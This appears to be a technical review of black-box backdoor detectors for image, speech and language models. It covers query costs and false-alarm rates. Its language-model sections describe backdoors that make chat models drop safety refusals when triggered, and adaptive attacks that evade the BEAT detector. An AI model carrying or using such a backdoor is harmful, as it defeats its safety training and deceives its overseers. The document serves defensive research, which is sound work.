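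AEVA and DL-TND differ in how they analyse perturbations as well as in their access to the model, so the accuracy gap between them doesn't show how much is lost by seeing only labels. Running AEVA on the same 120 models, once with exact gradients and once with estimated ones, would be a cleaner test. Guo and colleagues used exact gradients to study how perturbations concentrate on the trigger, but the accuracy figures they report are for the label-only version.

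The attacks chosen for the comparison also suit AEVA, because the BadNets and watermark triggers are much smaller than those that defeat it. The test of larger triggers covers only AEVA. Guo and colleagues say that white-box methods, including Neural Cleanse, also perform poorly on models with three or more target labels out of ten. Extra access to such models helps little if the detector still relies on a single class standing out.

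### Reusing the model for another task

BProm, by Huang and colleagues, instead uses scores to test how well a model can be adapted to a new task through visual prompting. The defender shrinks pictures from another dataset, surrounds them with a border, and adjusts the border's pixels to try to make the frozen model classify the pictures correctly. In a backdoored model, the target label's region touches the regions of all the other classes. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to match the new task's classes to the model's, so accuracy on the new task should be lower.

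They found some support for this by planting backdoors with several target labels in CIFAR-10 models and adapting them to STL-10, another set of small photographs. Accuracy on STL-10 was 32.9 per cent with one target label, 24.3 per cent with two and 23.4 per cent with three.

The full detector works as follows:

1. Train 20 small reference models on clean images from the suspect model's task, ten of them with a backdoor.
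2. Find a border for each reference model that adapts it to the new task.
3. Feed the adapted models some test pictures and train a classifier to tell clean from backdoored models by their confidence vectors, the lists of probabilities for all classes.
4. Find a border for the suspect model by trial and error, since its gradients are hidden, and give its confidence vectors to the classifier.

Using a tenth of the original test set as clean data, BProm had an AUROC of 1.000 for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and an average of 0.983 on traffic signs. Huang and colleagues trained its classifier only on BadNets models, so it detected types of backdoor that were absent from its training data. They compare these results with STRIP's average of 0.694 on CIFAR-10, but that figure measures how well STRIP ranks images, not models. MM-BD, which ranks models as BProm does, is a fairer comparison.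 It averaged 0.838 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on traffic signs.

Other results in the same work are harder to reconcile with perfect detection. For the blended attack on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 when 20 per cent of images were poisoned. At 5 per cent, the AUROC fell to 0.607, although the backdoor still worked on 99.6 per cent of triggered images. Against BadNets, they report an AUROC of 1 even at 0.2 per cent. For Tiny ImageNet, their text gives averages of 0.899 and 0.912 on two networks, while their table gives 0.979 and 0.992. BProm also performs poorly against all-to-all attacks, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

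BProm's basic signal is accuracy on the new task, which a defender can measure without scores by counting correct labels. Scores make it easier to find a good border, since they show small improvements before any label changes. A hard-label defender could still compare borders by counting how many pictures the model classifies correctly with each one. This version might be slower and less accurate, and Huang and colleagues did not test it.

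### Probing the last part of the network

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, report the highest accuracy on the largest collection of models in this group. Their detector, HTell, skips most of the network. An image classifier consists of a backbone, which turns the picture into a list of features $h$, and a head, which turns the features into a logit for each class. For a simple head, the logit of class $i$ is

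$$z_i = w_i^\top h + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights of that class and $b_i$ is a constant. HTell feeds random feature lists straight into the head and checks whether one class gets unusually high logits. It needs no images, gradients or search for a trigger.

Yu and colleagues reason that planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the target label's region in feature space, so random features are more likely to land there. Even a small change in the weights can have a large effect. For example, if the head takes 512 random features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and training raises every weight of the target label by 0.01, the average logit for that label rises by $512 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 2.56$. If the logits were equal before, the target label would now be about 13 times as probable as any other class.

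HTell first sends random-noise images through the backbone and measures the range of the output values. If none are negative, it draws random features from a uniform distribution. Otherwise, it draws them from a Gaussian distribution.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, with 21 types of attack and 14 network designs. It detected 99.03 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of the clean ones. HTell's and AEVA's developers each tested their own method, and they used different models, so the difference in accuracy does not measure how much extra access helps.

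Yu and colleagues assume that the defender can query the head without seeing its weights. This still requires more than ordinary score access, because the defender must separate the head from the backbone and submit features directly to it. Someone who has the model file can do this, but a customer who uploads pictures can't, even if the service returns every logit.

The customer could send random-noise pictures and count the predicted classes, which requires only labels. But these pictures pass through the backbone first, and the features they produce may cover a much smaller part of the feature space than HTell's random features. This test could therefore miss a backdoor that HTell finds easily. Yu and colleagues use noise pictures only to choose the range of the features, so their results don't show how often the test would miss one.

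## Tests on speech and language models

The detectors described so far take images as input, but attackers can also plant backdoors in models that recognise voices, obey spoken commands or answer questions. Three hard-label image detectors all failed when researchers ran them on a speech model. Chat models pose a different problem because they return sentences instead of class labels.

### Mixing and distorting a recording

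*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced an input-level detector for speech that needs only predicted labels. Like BBCaL, it looks for labels that are unusually stable or fragile, but it alters the recording in two different ways instead of using a single series of noisy copies.

The first kind of alteration should often change the label of a clean recording. The defender mixes the suspect recording $x$ with a randomly chosen clean utterance:

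$$\tilde x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{rand}}.$$

Mixing a recording of Anna with one of Ben often changes the label that a speaker-recognition model returns. If Anna's recording contains a trigger that survives the mixing, the model keeps returning the target speaker. STEP uses five random utterances at each of three values of $\alpha$, making 15 mixtures, and records the share of labels that change at each value. STRIP is similar but measures the entropy of the model's probabilities instead of counting label changes.

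The second kind should not change the label of a clean recording. STEP makes 11 mildly distorted copies by adding noise, adding or removing room echo, cutting high frequencies, resampling the audio or changing its speed. The model should still recognise Anna, but a trigger that depends on a precise acoustic pattern may stop working.

These invented results show why STEP needs both:

| | Labels changed by 15 mixtures | Labels changed by 11 distortions |
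|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 11 | 1 |
| Recording with an added tone | 1 | 2 |
| Recording with a room's echo as the trigger | 10 | 9 |

The mixtures expose the tone and the distortions expose the echo.

The defender then trains a one-class detector for each kind of alteration, which learns from clean recordings what normal results look like and scores how far a new recording departs from them. Wang and colleagues used one-class support vector machines with a linear kernel, which compute a weighted sum of the results and treat a low sum as abnormal. The weights are sums of clean results, which are never negative, so the weights are never negative either. Each extra label change therefore makes a recording look more normal or leaves its score the same. This is correct for mixtures, but under distortion a label change should make a recording look less normal. Their program presumably recodes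 the distortion results, for example by recording a 1 for each label that stays the same, but the paper does not mention this.

STEP scales both anomaly scores to between 0 and 1 and combines them:

$$s = (1-\beta)\,s_{\text{dist}} + \beta\,s_{\text{mix}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{dist}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each score on clean recordings, so the steadier score gets more weight. If the variances are 0.01 for mixtures and 0.04 for distortions, $\beta$ is 0.8. A recording that scores 0.1 on mixtures and 0.9 on distortions gets a combined score of 0.26. Averaging can thus weaken an alarm from only one of the two detectors.

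The mixing formula also ignores how loud the two recordings are. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, noticed this problem when they adapted STRIP to speech. They multiply the added signal $p$ by

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x^2(t)}{10^{q/10}\sum_t p^2(t)}},$$

which fixes the ratio between the two signals at $q$ decibels. If the suspect recording has a total energy of 4, the added one has 100 and $q$ is 0, then $\alpha = 0.2$ and both contribute equally. Their detector needs probabilities to compute entropy, but this correction does not, so STEP could use it too.

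### Recognising 251 speakers

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a speaker-recognition network on recordings of 251 people reading audiobooks. They poisoned 20 per cent of the training data with each of seven attacks in turn. SineTone adds a fixed tone, Ultrasonic adds a tone too high for people to hear, and Natural adds an everyday background sound. PBSM changes the pitch and hides a sound in the recording, JingleBack applies stylistic audio effects, EmoBack changes the speaker's emotional tone, and TrojanRoom adds the echo of a particular room. Every attack succeeded on at least 95.8 per cent of triggered recordings.

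The table gives each detector's AUROC:

| Attack | STEP | STRIP (sees scores) | SCALE-UP | NEO | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.5005 | 0.4891 | 0.0882 |
| Ultrasonic | 1.0000 | 0.9997 | 0.4999 | 0.4727 | 0.8536 |
| Natural | 0.9985 | 1.0000 | 0.5000 | 0.5014 | 0.1034 |
| PBSM | 0.9734 | 0.9161 | 0.5000 | 0.4982 | 0.1640 |
| JingleBack | 0.9496 | 0.8842 | 0.5000 | 0.5017 | 0.2104 |
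| EmoBack | 0.9765 | 0.7656 | 0.5001 | 0.5016 | 0.1302 |
| TrojanRoom | 0.9567 | 0.7623 | 0.5001 | 0.5044 | 0.0477 |
| Average | 0.9792 | 0.9039 | 0.5001 | 0.4956 | 0.2282 |

STEP's equal error rate averaged 4.54 per cent. This rate is measured at the threshold where the share of clean recordings the detector wrongly flags equals the share of triggered recordings it misses. Against the PBSM attack the rate was 8.47 per cent, so the detector would wrongly flag about one clean recording in twelve at that threshold.

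Wang and colleagues also tested the two halves of STEP separately. Adding STRIP's results gives a rough idea of how much scores help:

| Method | SineTone | EmoBack | TrojanRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures, counting label changes | 0.998 | 0.566 | 0.581 |
| Mixtures, measuring entropy (STRIP) | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| Distortions, counting label changes | 0.895 | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| STEP | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.957 |

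Access to scores barely changed the AUROC for the tone attack but raised it by about 0.2 for the other two. The comparison isn't exact, because STRIP used ten mixtures per recording and no one-class detector. But distorting recordings and using only the labels detected those two attacks much better than mixing recordings and using the scores, so the choice of test mattered more than access to scores.

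The results also match a finding from images. In Hu and colleagues' tests, BadNets patches keep the target label through heavy noise, and sounds added to a recording behave similarly. Triggers that transform the whole recording behave more like WaNet's warp, which fails after a small disturbance.

STEP's lead over the other detectors calls for the usual caution, because its developers ran the comparison. STEP also learns from clean recordings of the same kind, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with BBCaL, the most similar image detector. They report no tests with less than 20 per cent of the data poisoned, which is a high rate for a real attack.

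### Why SCALE-UP fell to chance

The audio version of SCALE-UP makes a recording louder, using five factors from 1.2 to 2, instead of brightening an image. Wang and colleagues explain that speech models usually normalise each recording before classifying it, which cancels any change in volume. Suppose the model divides a recording by its largest absolute value. For any factor $n > 0$,

$$\frac{n\,x}{\max|n\,x|} = \frac{x}{\max|x|}.$$

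Peak normalisation divides each recording by its largest absolute value, which undoes the scaling. A recording with the values 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 becomes 0.25, −0.5 and 1. Doubling the volume first gives 0.2, −0.4 and 0.8, which normalise to the same three numbers. The network therefore receives the same input for every scaled copy and predicts the same label. All recordings, clean or triggered, have an SPC of 1, so SPC can't separate them and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

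Image models usually normalise all pictures with the same constants, calculated from the whole dataset, so a brightened picture stays brighter than the original.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues tested a speaker-verification system, which accepts or rejects a voice by comparing it with an enrolled one. The system's code did not normalise each recording, and SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.98, while STEP's was 0.998. The trigger was equivalent to a fixed tone, which SCALE-UP could not detect in the main experiment, so an easier type of trigger doesn't explain the improvement. But the network, training data and task also differed. Running the original network without normalisation would show whether normalisation was the cause.

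A defender can detect this failure using clean recordings alone. If making the recordings louder never changes their labels, the test isn't measuring anything. The same check would reveal an image service that adjusts each picture to a standard brightness.

### When the ranking is backwards

TeCo fails in a different way. Its average AUROC of 0.228 means that it gives a random triggered recording a higher suspicion score than a random clean one only 23 per cent of the time. The scores contain useful information, but they are reversed, with clean recordings usually rated as more suspicious than triggered ones.

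Reversing the ranking would raise the average to 0.772 and the TrojanRoom result from 0.048 to 0.952. But it would lower the result for Ultrasonic, the one attack TeCo detected, from 0.854 to 0.146. A defender without triggered recordings can't tell whether to reverse the ranking for the attack they face.

Wang and colleagues think the corruptions damaged clean speech more than the triggers. TeCo then rates a trigger that survives every corruption as safer than clean speech, as it does with stable image triggers. An ultrasonic tone may have been the exception because removing high frequencies destroys it while other corruptions leave it intact. That would produce the uneven results that TeCo flags, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

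NEO's known weakness against triggers that spread over the whole input also applies to speech. The audio version replaced ten random segments, each a tenth of a second long, with noise, so a trigger such as an echo or a change of emotional tone remains in the rest of the recording.

### Other models, other tasks and real rooms

Wang and colleagues tested whether STEP works beyond one network by keeping its settings fixed and changing the model, the task or both. The command recognisers assign one-second recordings to 12 classes. For each model, the defender only has to collect new results from clean recordings and retrain the one-class detectors.

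| Network | Task | Average AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector (main experiment) | Speakers | 0.979 | 4.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Speakers | 0.983 | 3.6% |
| x-vector | Commands | 0.975 | 4.4% |
| Convolutional network | Commands | 0.926 | 10.6% |
| Recurrent network | Commands | 0.915 | 11.7% |

Changing only the network or only the task made little difference. Changing both more than doubled the error rate.

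They also played ten triggered recordings for each combination of three attacks and two tasks through a loudspeaker in a meeting room, and recorded each with three phones, which produced 180 new recordings. The attacks still worked on about 175 of them, and STEP detected all of those.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the 180 recordings came from only 60 originals, so they aren't independent tests. Wang and colleagues also give no false positive rate for clean speech recorded in the same room, so the detector could have caught all 175 by flagging everything recorded there. The room adds echo and noise, which could make clean recordings look abnormal too.

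Wang and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but did not run any. They argue that a trigger strong enough to survive distortions would probably also dominate the mixtures, so evading both tests would be hard. This is plausible for an attacker who can only design the trigger. An attacker who controls the training could also add mixtures of triggered recordings with other voices and give them their normal labels. The network might then learn to ignore the trigger in mixtures. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoor that evaded SCALE-UP, so STEP needs a similar test.

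### From class labels to free text

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so a defender can easily check whether two answers are the same. A chat model can refuse a request in different words, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" or "That would be illegal", so the defender has to compare the meanings of its answers.

Free text also has an advantage, because chat models usually pick each word at random according to its probability. The defender can therefore learn more about the hidden probabilities by repeating a question, without adding noise as with an image. The share of refusals among $K$ answers estimates the model's probability of refusing, with the same standard error as the share of noisy image copies that keep their label. Ten answers are enough to tell a model that refuses 90 per cent of the time from one that refuses 10 per cent of the time. They are too few to detect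 rare answers reliably, since one with a probability of 1 per cent has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among them.

This works only if the service returns random samples. At a temperature setting of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so repeating the question adds no information.

### Probing for a missing refusal

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, used repeated sampling to build BEAT, a detector for backdoors that disable a chat model's safety training. The backdoored model refuses harmful requests until one contains the trigger, and then it complies. The harmful answer depends on the request, so there is no fixed target output to look for. BEAT looks for refusals that disappear:

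1. Choose a harmful request as the probe, such as one for a program to hack into a government database. Out of ten candidates, take the one that gets the most consistent answers, since this usually means that the model reliably refuses it.
2. Send the probe ten times and keep the first ten words of each answer. The defender can store these answers and reuse them.
3. Add the suspect prompt after the probe and sample ten more answers.
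4. Convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning, using a small language model.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers, and flag the prompt if it exceeds a threshold.

The distance is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one set into the other:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\, d(Y_i, Y'_j), \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = \sum_i f_{ij} = \tfrac1K, \quad f_{ij} \ge 0.$$

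Here $d$ is the difference in meaning between two answers, and $f_{ij}$ is how much of answer $Y_i$ the calculation matches with answer $Y'_j$. Suppose all refusals are at distance 0 from each other and distance 1 from any answer that complies. If the model refuses ten times out of ten when the probe is sent alone, and nine times out of ten with a clean prompt attached, the distance between the two sets of answers is 0.1. If it refuses only two times out of ten with a triggered prompt attached, the distance from the probe-only answers is 0.8.

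Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with three triggers each, and on five models that other researchers had backdoored. BEAT's average AUROC was 0.996, and it caught every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. With a threshold set using clean prompts, it caught 99 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts and flagged 5 to 8 per cent of clean ones. Two other methods, which also need only text, delete words from the prompt or translate it into German and back, then check how much the answer changes. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

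A much simpler comparison, counting the first word of each answer, still had an average AUROC of 0.991. Accuracy fell when the defender kept more than ten words of each answer, probably because the explanations that follow a refusal vary even when the decision is the same.

STRIP's central assumption, that triggers make the output unusually stable, did not hold for this kind of backdoor. Yi and colleagues added a harmless question about flying a kite to each prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the first word changed. The changes for triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily. This is understandable, because a safety-trained model also responds consistently to harmful requests without a trigger, by refusing them.

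### Evading BEAT

Yi and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attacker's change | BEAT's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse the defender's probe even with the trigger | 0.426 |
| Begin each triggered answer with a refusal, then comply | 0.474 |
| Tell the model in the prompt to begin with a refusal | 0.886 |
| Make the trigger work only on some harmful requests | 0.997 |
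| Spread the harmful answer over two replies | 0.999 |

Keeping 50 words of each answer instead of ten raised the second result to 0.961. In response to the first result, Yi and colleagues argue that the attacker can't know the probe if the defender keeps it secret and changes it. That helps against an attacker who trains on one particular probe. But BEAT always joins two requests, so an attacker might train the model to ignore the trigger whenever a message contains more than one. Keeping the probe secret wouldn't prevent this attack, which Yi and colleagues did not test.

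They also tried penalising changes in the model's output during training. The strongest penalty lowered the AUROC to 0.800, but the backdoor then worked only 15 per cent of the time.

A later test gave much worse results, even though the attacker did not try to evade detection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEAT found a signal on only one of five backdoored models, Llama-3B-Instruct. It caught 2 per cent of that model's triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, while flagging prompts at random would have caught 5 per cent. On the other four models, BEAT did no better than chance.

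BEAT did poorly partly because it needs a model that normally refuses the probe. Base models, which have had no safety training, often comply with the probe even without a trigger, so a trigger can't remove many refusals. In the new test, clean prompts changed the answers to the probe more than triggered ones did, which reversed the ranking. A lack of safety training doesn't explain the poor result on Llama-3B-Instruct, which has had such training. A defender should first check that the model reliably refuses the probe and that clean prompts don't change this.

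### Language models used as classifiers

Companies also use language models to sort text, for example to label comments as toxic or harmless. If the service returns only the label, the defender has only hard-label access. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested a text version of BBCaL that edits the input step by step and checks for label changes. They planted four types of backdoor in classifiers for film reviews, questions, online comments and news.

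BBCaL performed badly. For the classifiers based on Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 and averaged 0.32 over the 20 combinations of dataset and attack. It usually rated clean texts as more suspicious than triggered ones. With a false positive budget of 5 per cent, it missed nearly every successful attack. Because BBCaL has few possible scores, many texts tied, and at the chosen threshold it often flagged no clean texts and almost no triggered ones. SCALE-UP has the same problem with images because it has only six possible scores.

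Liu and Zou's own method, Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a one-sentence summary as well as a label. It then measures how much of the summary comes from the input:

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{words}},\, G_{\text{similarity}}\}.$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. $G_{\text{similarity}}$ compares the summary with each clause of the input, giving more weight to rare words. Suppose a review calls a film "god awful", but a trigger makes the model label the review "positive". If the model's summary is "A charming and moving story", none of its content words come from the review, so both measures are 0 and the drift is 1.

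Groundedness Drift had an AUROC of at least 0.94 in 39 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and 0.749 in the other. It uses 256 clean texts to set thresholds and flagged at most 3.7 per cent of clean texts in the tests.

A summary gives the defender much more information than a label, so these results don't apply to a service that returns only labels. The method also fails if the attacker trains the model to write convincing explanations. On news articles, such training lowered the AUROC to between 0.365 and 0.565. Liu and Zou then added queries, such as asking the model to classify only the passage it had quoted as evidence. This raised the AUROC to between 0.630 and 0.670, but about half the attacks still went undetected at a false positive rate of 10 per cent.

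Other detectors for language models need information that a text-only service does not return. For example, *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for runs of words that the model produces with unusually high confidence. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute because the defender would have to estimate a separate probability for every word in the answer.

### Letting a model answer itself

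BEAT and Groundedness Drift check individual inputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) audits the whole model by sending each answer back as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain expect the conversation to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger.

One study planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. In each model, it started a chain of up to ten steps from each of 20 ordinary prompts. In one chain, the request "Can you help me?" led to questions about data, then to a request to share it, and at the sixth step to malicious output. Of the 120 chains, 23 set off a backdoor, with at least one in each of five models. Sending the same prompt ten times set off a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

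The method also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2. One came from an answer that mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. The backdoored version of the same model set off only one alarm, which is no evidence that the method detected the backdoor. If one alarm is enough to reject a model, the method rejected five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones.

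The result for Phi-4 also depends on a single chain out of 20. If each chain has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 chains will find the backdoor only $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64$ per cent of the time. Hasan and Hossain report that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but they found this cut-off using the same data.

Several choices made these backdoors easier to find than a real one might be. Malicious examples made up 80 per cent of the fine-tuning data. The triggers were ordinary phrases such as "show my login credentials", which a conversation can reach by drifting from one topic to another. The malicious output was an explicit label naming the type of attack. A conversation is much less likely to reach a trigger such as "SpyL4bb", which one model in the BEAT tests used. Even if it did, the defender would have to recognise the answer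 as malicious.

Hasan and Hossain also describe ICLScan, a model-level detector from 2025. It puts a few examples of a new trigger into the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it unusually easily. Its reported AUROC was close to 1 with 10 to 20 queries. But the defender must already know what kind of malicious output the backdoor produces, whereas self-feeding only requires the defender to recognise such output when it appears.

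## Query costs and false alarms in deployed services

A company that screens live inputs must pay for every altered copy it sends, wait for the answers and handle every false alarm. Experiments on the leading detectors show little about how this works in practice, because researchers used models they had trained themselves. Wang and colleagues came closest to real conditions when they tested STEP in a meeting room, but they still classified the recordings with their own model. None of the papers on SCALE-UP, TeCo, AEVA and STEP reports results from a live service, so they don't show how often ordinary customers would set off an alarm.

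It is unclear how many services return only a class. Wang and colleagues call this the standard interface of most commercial prediction services, but they cite no survey or documentation. A customer can check a particular service by looking at one response. If it includes a confidence score, the customer can also use detectors that need scores, such as STRIP.

### Queries per test

The table counts every query, including the one for the unaltered input:

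| Detector | What it tests | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | One image | 6 |
| STEP | One recording | 27 |
| TeCo | One image | At most 76 |
| Model X-ray | One model | 200,000 |
| AEVA, one gradient step | One ten-class model | 720,000 |

Wang and colleagues give 26 for STEP because they leave out the unaltered recording.

The number of queries TeCo needs depends on the severity at which corruptions change the predicted label. It needs 16 if every corruption changes the label at the lowest severity, and about 54 if the label first changes at severity 3 or 4.

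A defender can also use fewer queries by testing fewer types of corruption, but detection becomes less accurate. Liu and colleagues divided the 15 types into four groups and averaged the AUROC over their attacks, datasets and networks. The average was 0.945 with all 15 types and 0.906 with only the three noise types and four blur types, which need at most 36 queries. With the noise types alone, which need at most 16 queries, it fell to 0.780.

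AEVA tests every pair of target and source classes, and Guo and colleagues used 40 images per source class and 200 queries per gradient estimate. For a model with $K$ classes, one gradient step therefore takes

$$Q = K \times (K-1) \times 40 \times 200 = 8{,}000\,K(K-1)$$

queries. This is 720,000 for ten classes, 79.2 million for 100 and 318.4 million for 200. These figures are arithmetic from the settings, not measured counts, and they leave out the binary search that puts each image on the decision boundary. At 18 queries per image, the precision that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright chose for CIFAR-10, the search would add 64,800 queries on a ten-class model. AEVA repeats the search before each gradient estimate, so every further step costs about as much as the first.

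The total number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. Using images from only eight source classes, as in one of the Tiny ImageNet experiments, would reduce a step on a 200-class model to about 12.8 million queries.

### Converting queries to money and time

Suppose a service charges $1 per 1,000 predictions, a price invented to make the conversion easy. The last column of the table applies the limit of 1,800 queries a minute that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cite for Google's image service in 2019.

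| Task | Queries | Cost | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a million images without a test | 1 million | $1,000 | 9 hours |
| Classify and screen them with SCALE-UP | 6 million | $6,000 | 2.3 days |
| Classify and screen them with TeCo, worst case | 76 million | $76,000 | 29 days |
| Audit a model with Model X-ray | 200,000 | $200 | 1.9 hours |
| One AEVA step, 10 classes | 720,000 | $720 | 6.7 hours |
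| One AEVA step, 100 classes | 79.2 million | $79,200 | 31 days |
| One AEVA step, 200 classes | 318.4 million | $318,400 | 123 days |

For a model with few classes, an audit can be cheaper than screening. Ten AEVA steps on a ten-class model would cost about $7,200, as much as the extra queries for screening 1.44 million images with SCALE-UP. The customer pays for screening with every image, but for an audit only once for each version of the model.

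AEVA is impractical for a customer of a service with 100 or more classes, at least at this price and limit. A month-long audit also depends on the operator not updating the model in that time. Someone who has the model on their own device pays only for computing time and can ignore the limit.

### How SCALE-UP can run only 5 per cent slower

SCALE-UP makes six predictions for every one an unprotected model makes, but Guo and colleagues found that it took only about 5 per cent longer on CIFAR-10. They ran the copies of each image through the network in one batch. A graphics card performs many calculations in parallel, and a single 32×32 image uses only part of its capacity, so a few more images add little time.

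The measurement shows how long one customer waits on an otherwise idle NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, averaged over 1,000 runs. The test needs more than 5 per cent extra computation, because the network still has to classify all the copies. On a busy server whose card is already full, screening every image with SCALE-UP could cut the number of customers served to about a sixth. Larger images also leave less spare capacity. A 224×224 image, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

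If a customer can send only one picture per request and waits a tenth of a second for each answer before sending the next, SCALE-UP takes 0.6 seconds, STEP 2.7 seconds and TeCo up to 7.6 seconds. Sending requests in parallel would shorten the wait if the service allows it. Wang and colleagues suggest running STEP's altered recordings as a batch, since they don't depend on one another's results. A customer using TeCo could also send all 75 corrupted copies at once, but would then no longer save queries by stopping early.

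These delays matter for a door lock or a voice assistant, where someone is waiting. A service that sorts photographs overnight can tolerate them.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and a detector catches 90 per cent of triggered inputs with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Among a million inputs, 100 carry a trigger and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms, about 0.2 per cent, are correct. At ten seconds per alarm, checking them all would take one person about 139 hours.

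In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs carries a trigger, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half the alarms to be correct, the detector must flag as many triggered inputs as clean ones:

$$f = \frac{\pi d}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.9999} \approx 0.00009.$$

That is a false positive rate of 0.009 per cent, or one clean input in about 11,000.

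The published error rates are well above this. Liu and colleagues report TeCo's false positive rate at the threshold that gave the best F1 score for each attack. The averages for their ten combinations of dataset and network range from 3 to 17 per cent. In a more realistic test on CIFAR-10, they chose the threshold using BadNets and applied it to six other attacks. The next table applies the formula to that test and to other published results, again with one triggered input in 10,000:

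| Test | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo, threshold chosen on BadNets | 95.0% | 15.1% | 0.06% |
| STEP, average of seven attacks | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| TeCo, 14×14 trigger on ImageNet200 | 99.98% | 0.49% | 2% |
| STEP, ultrasonic tone | 99.94% | 0.06% | 14% |

The STEP figures use the threshold at which the false-positive and false-negative rates are equal. Even in STEP's best case, about six in seven alarms would be false.

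These figures may understate what the detectors can do. About half the inputs in TeCo's tests carried triggers, so the threshold with the best F1 score was fairly lenient. Where triggers are rare, a defender would choose a stricter threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers. The main results for SCALE-UP, TeCo and STEP don't show what share of triggers each would still catch at a false positive rate of 0.009 per cent. Guo and colleagues plot SCALE-UP's trade-off between detections and false alarms, but they tabulate AUROCs. SCALE-UP also has only six possible scores, so a defender can't keep raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

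Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.009 per cent requires many clean inputs. Liu and colleagues used between 10,000 and 12,630 clean images per dataset, and a detector with that rate would flag about one image in each. Even if it flagged none of 10,000, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.009 per cent, a tester would need to run about 33,000 clean images without a false alarm.

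A defender who sets the threshold from clean data faces the same problem. STEP lets the defender choose a target false positive rate and finds the matching threshold on clean recordings. With 1,000 recordings, the defender can't tell a threshold that flags one in 2,000 from one that flags one in 20,000. Liu and colleagues tried setting TeCo's threshold to the average score of one to 50 clean images. With 50 images, this classified about 90 per cent of test images correctly, but a threshold at the average isn't designed to make false alarms rare.

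### Making the alarms more useful

Running a second test only on flagged images adds few queries. If SCALE-UP flags 5 per cent of images and TeCo checks those, the average is at most 9.75 queries per image. If the two tests made independent errors, and each had a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 0.2 per cent to 3 per cent.

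Requiring alarms from both SCALE-UP and TeCo would probably do worse, however, because an image with a patch that survives every alteration could get the highest possible score from SCALE-UP and a score of 0 from TeCo. The combined rule would then discard SCALE-UP's correct detection.

The operator could also count alarms by predicted class, since an attacker who uses the backdoor repeatedly adds alarms to the same class. If the clean inputs among the earlier million are spread evenly over 100 classes, each class has about 500 false alarms, with a typical chance variation of about 22. The 90 correct alarms would raise the target class's count to around 590, which is hard to explain by chance. With ten classes, each would have about 5,000 false alarms with a typical variation of 69, so 90 more would be easy to miss. The operator also needs to know the normal rate for each class, because some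 classes produce more false alarms than others.

A much larger share of alarms are correct when there is already a reason to suspect the input. Suppose a face-recognition lock has admitted a stranger, and the building's manager tests the picture that opened it. If half of all such pictures carry a trigger, a detector that flags 90 per cent of triggered pictures and 5 per cent of clean ones is correct in about 95 per cent of its alarms.

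The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what the service does after an alarm. A lock that asks a flagged person to look at the camera again causes little trouble even if most alarms are false, but a bank that freezes an account after every alarm needs a far lower rate.

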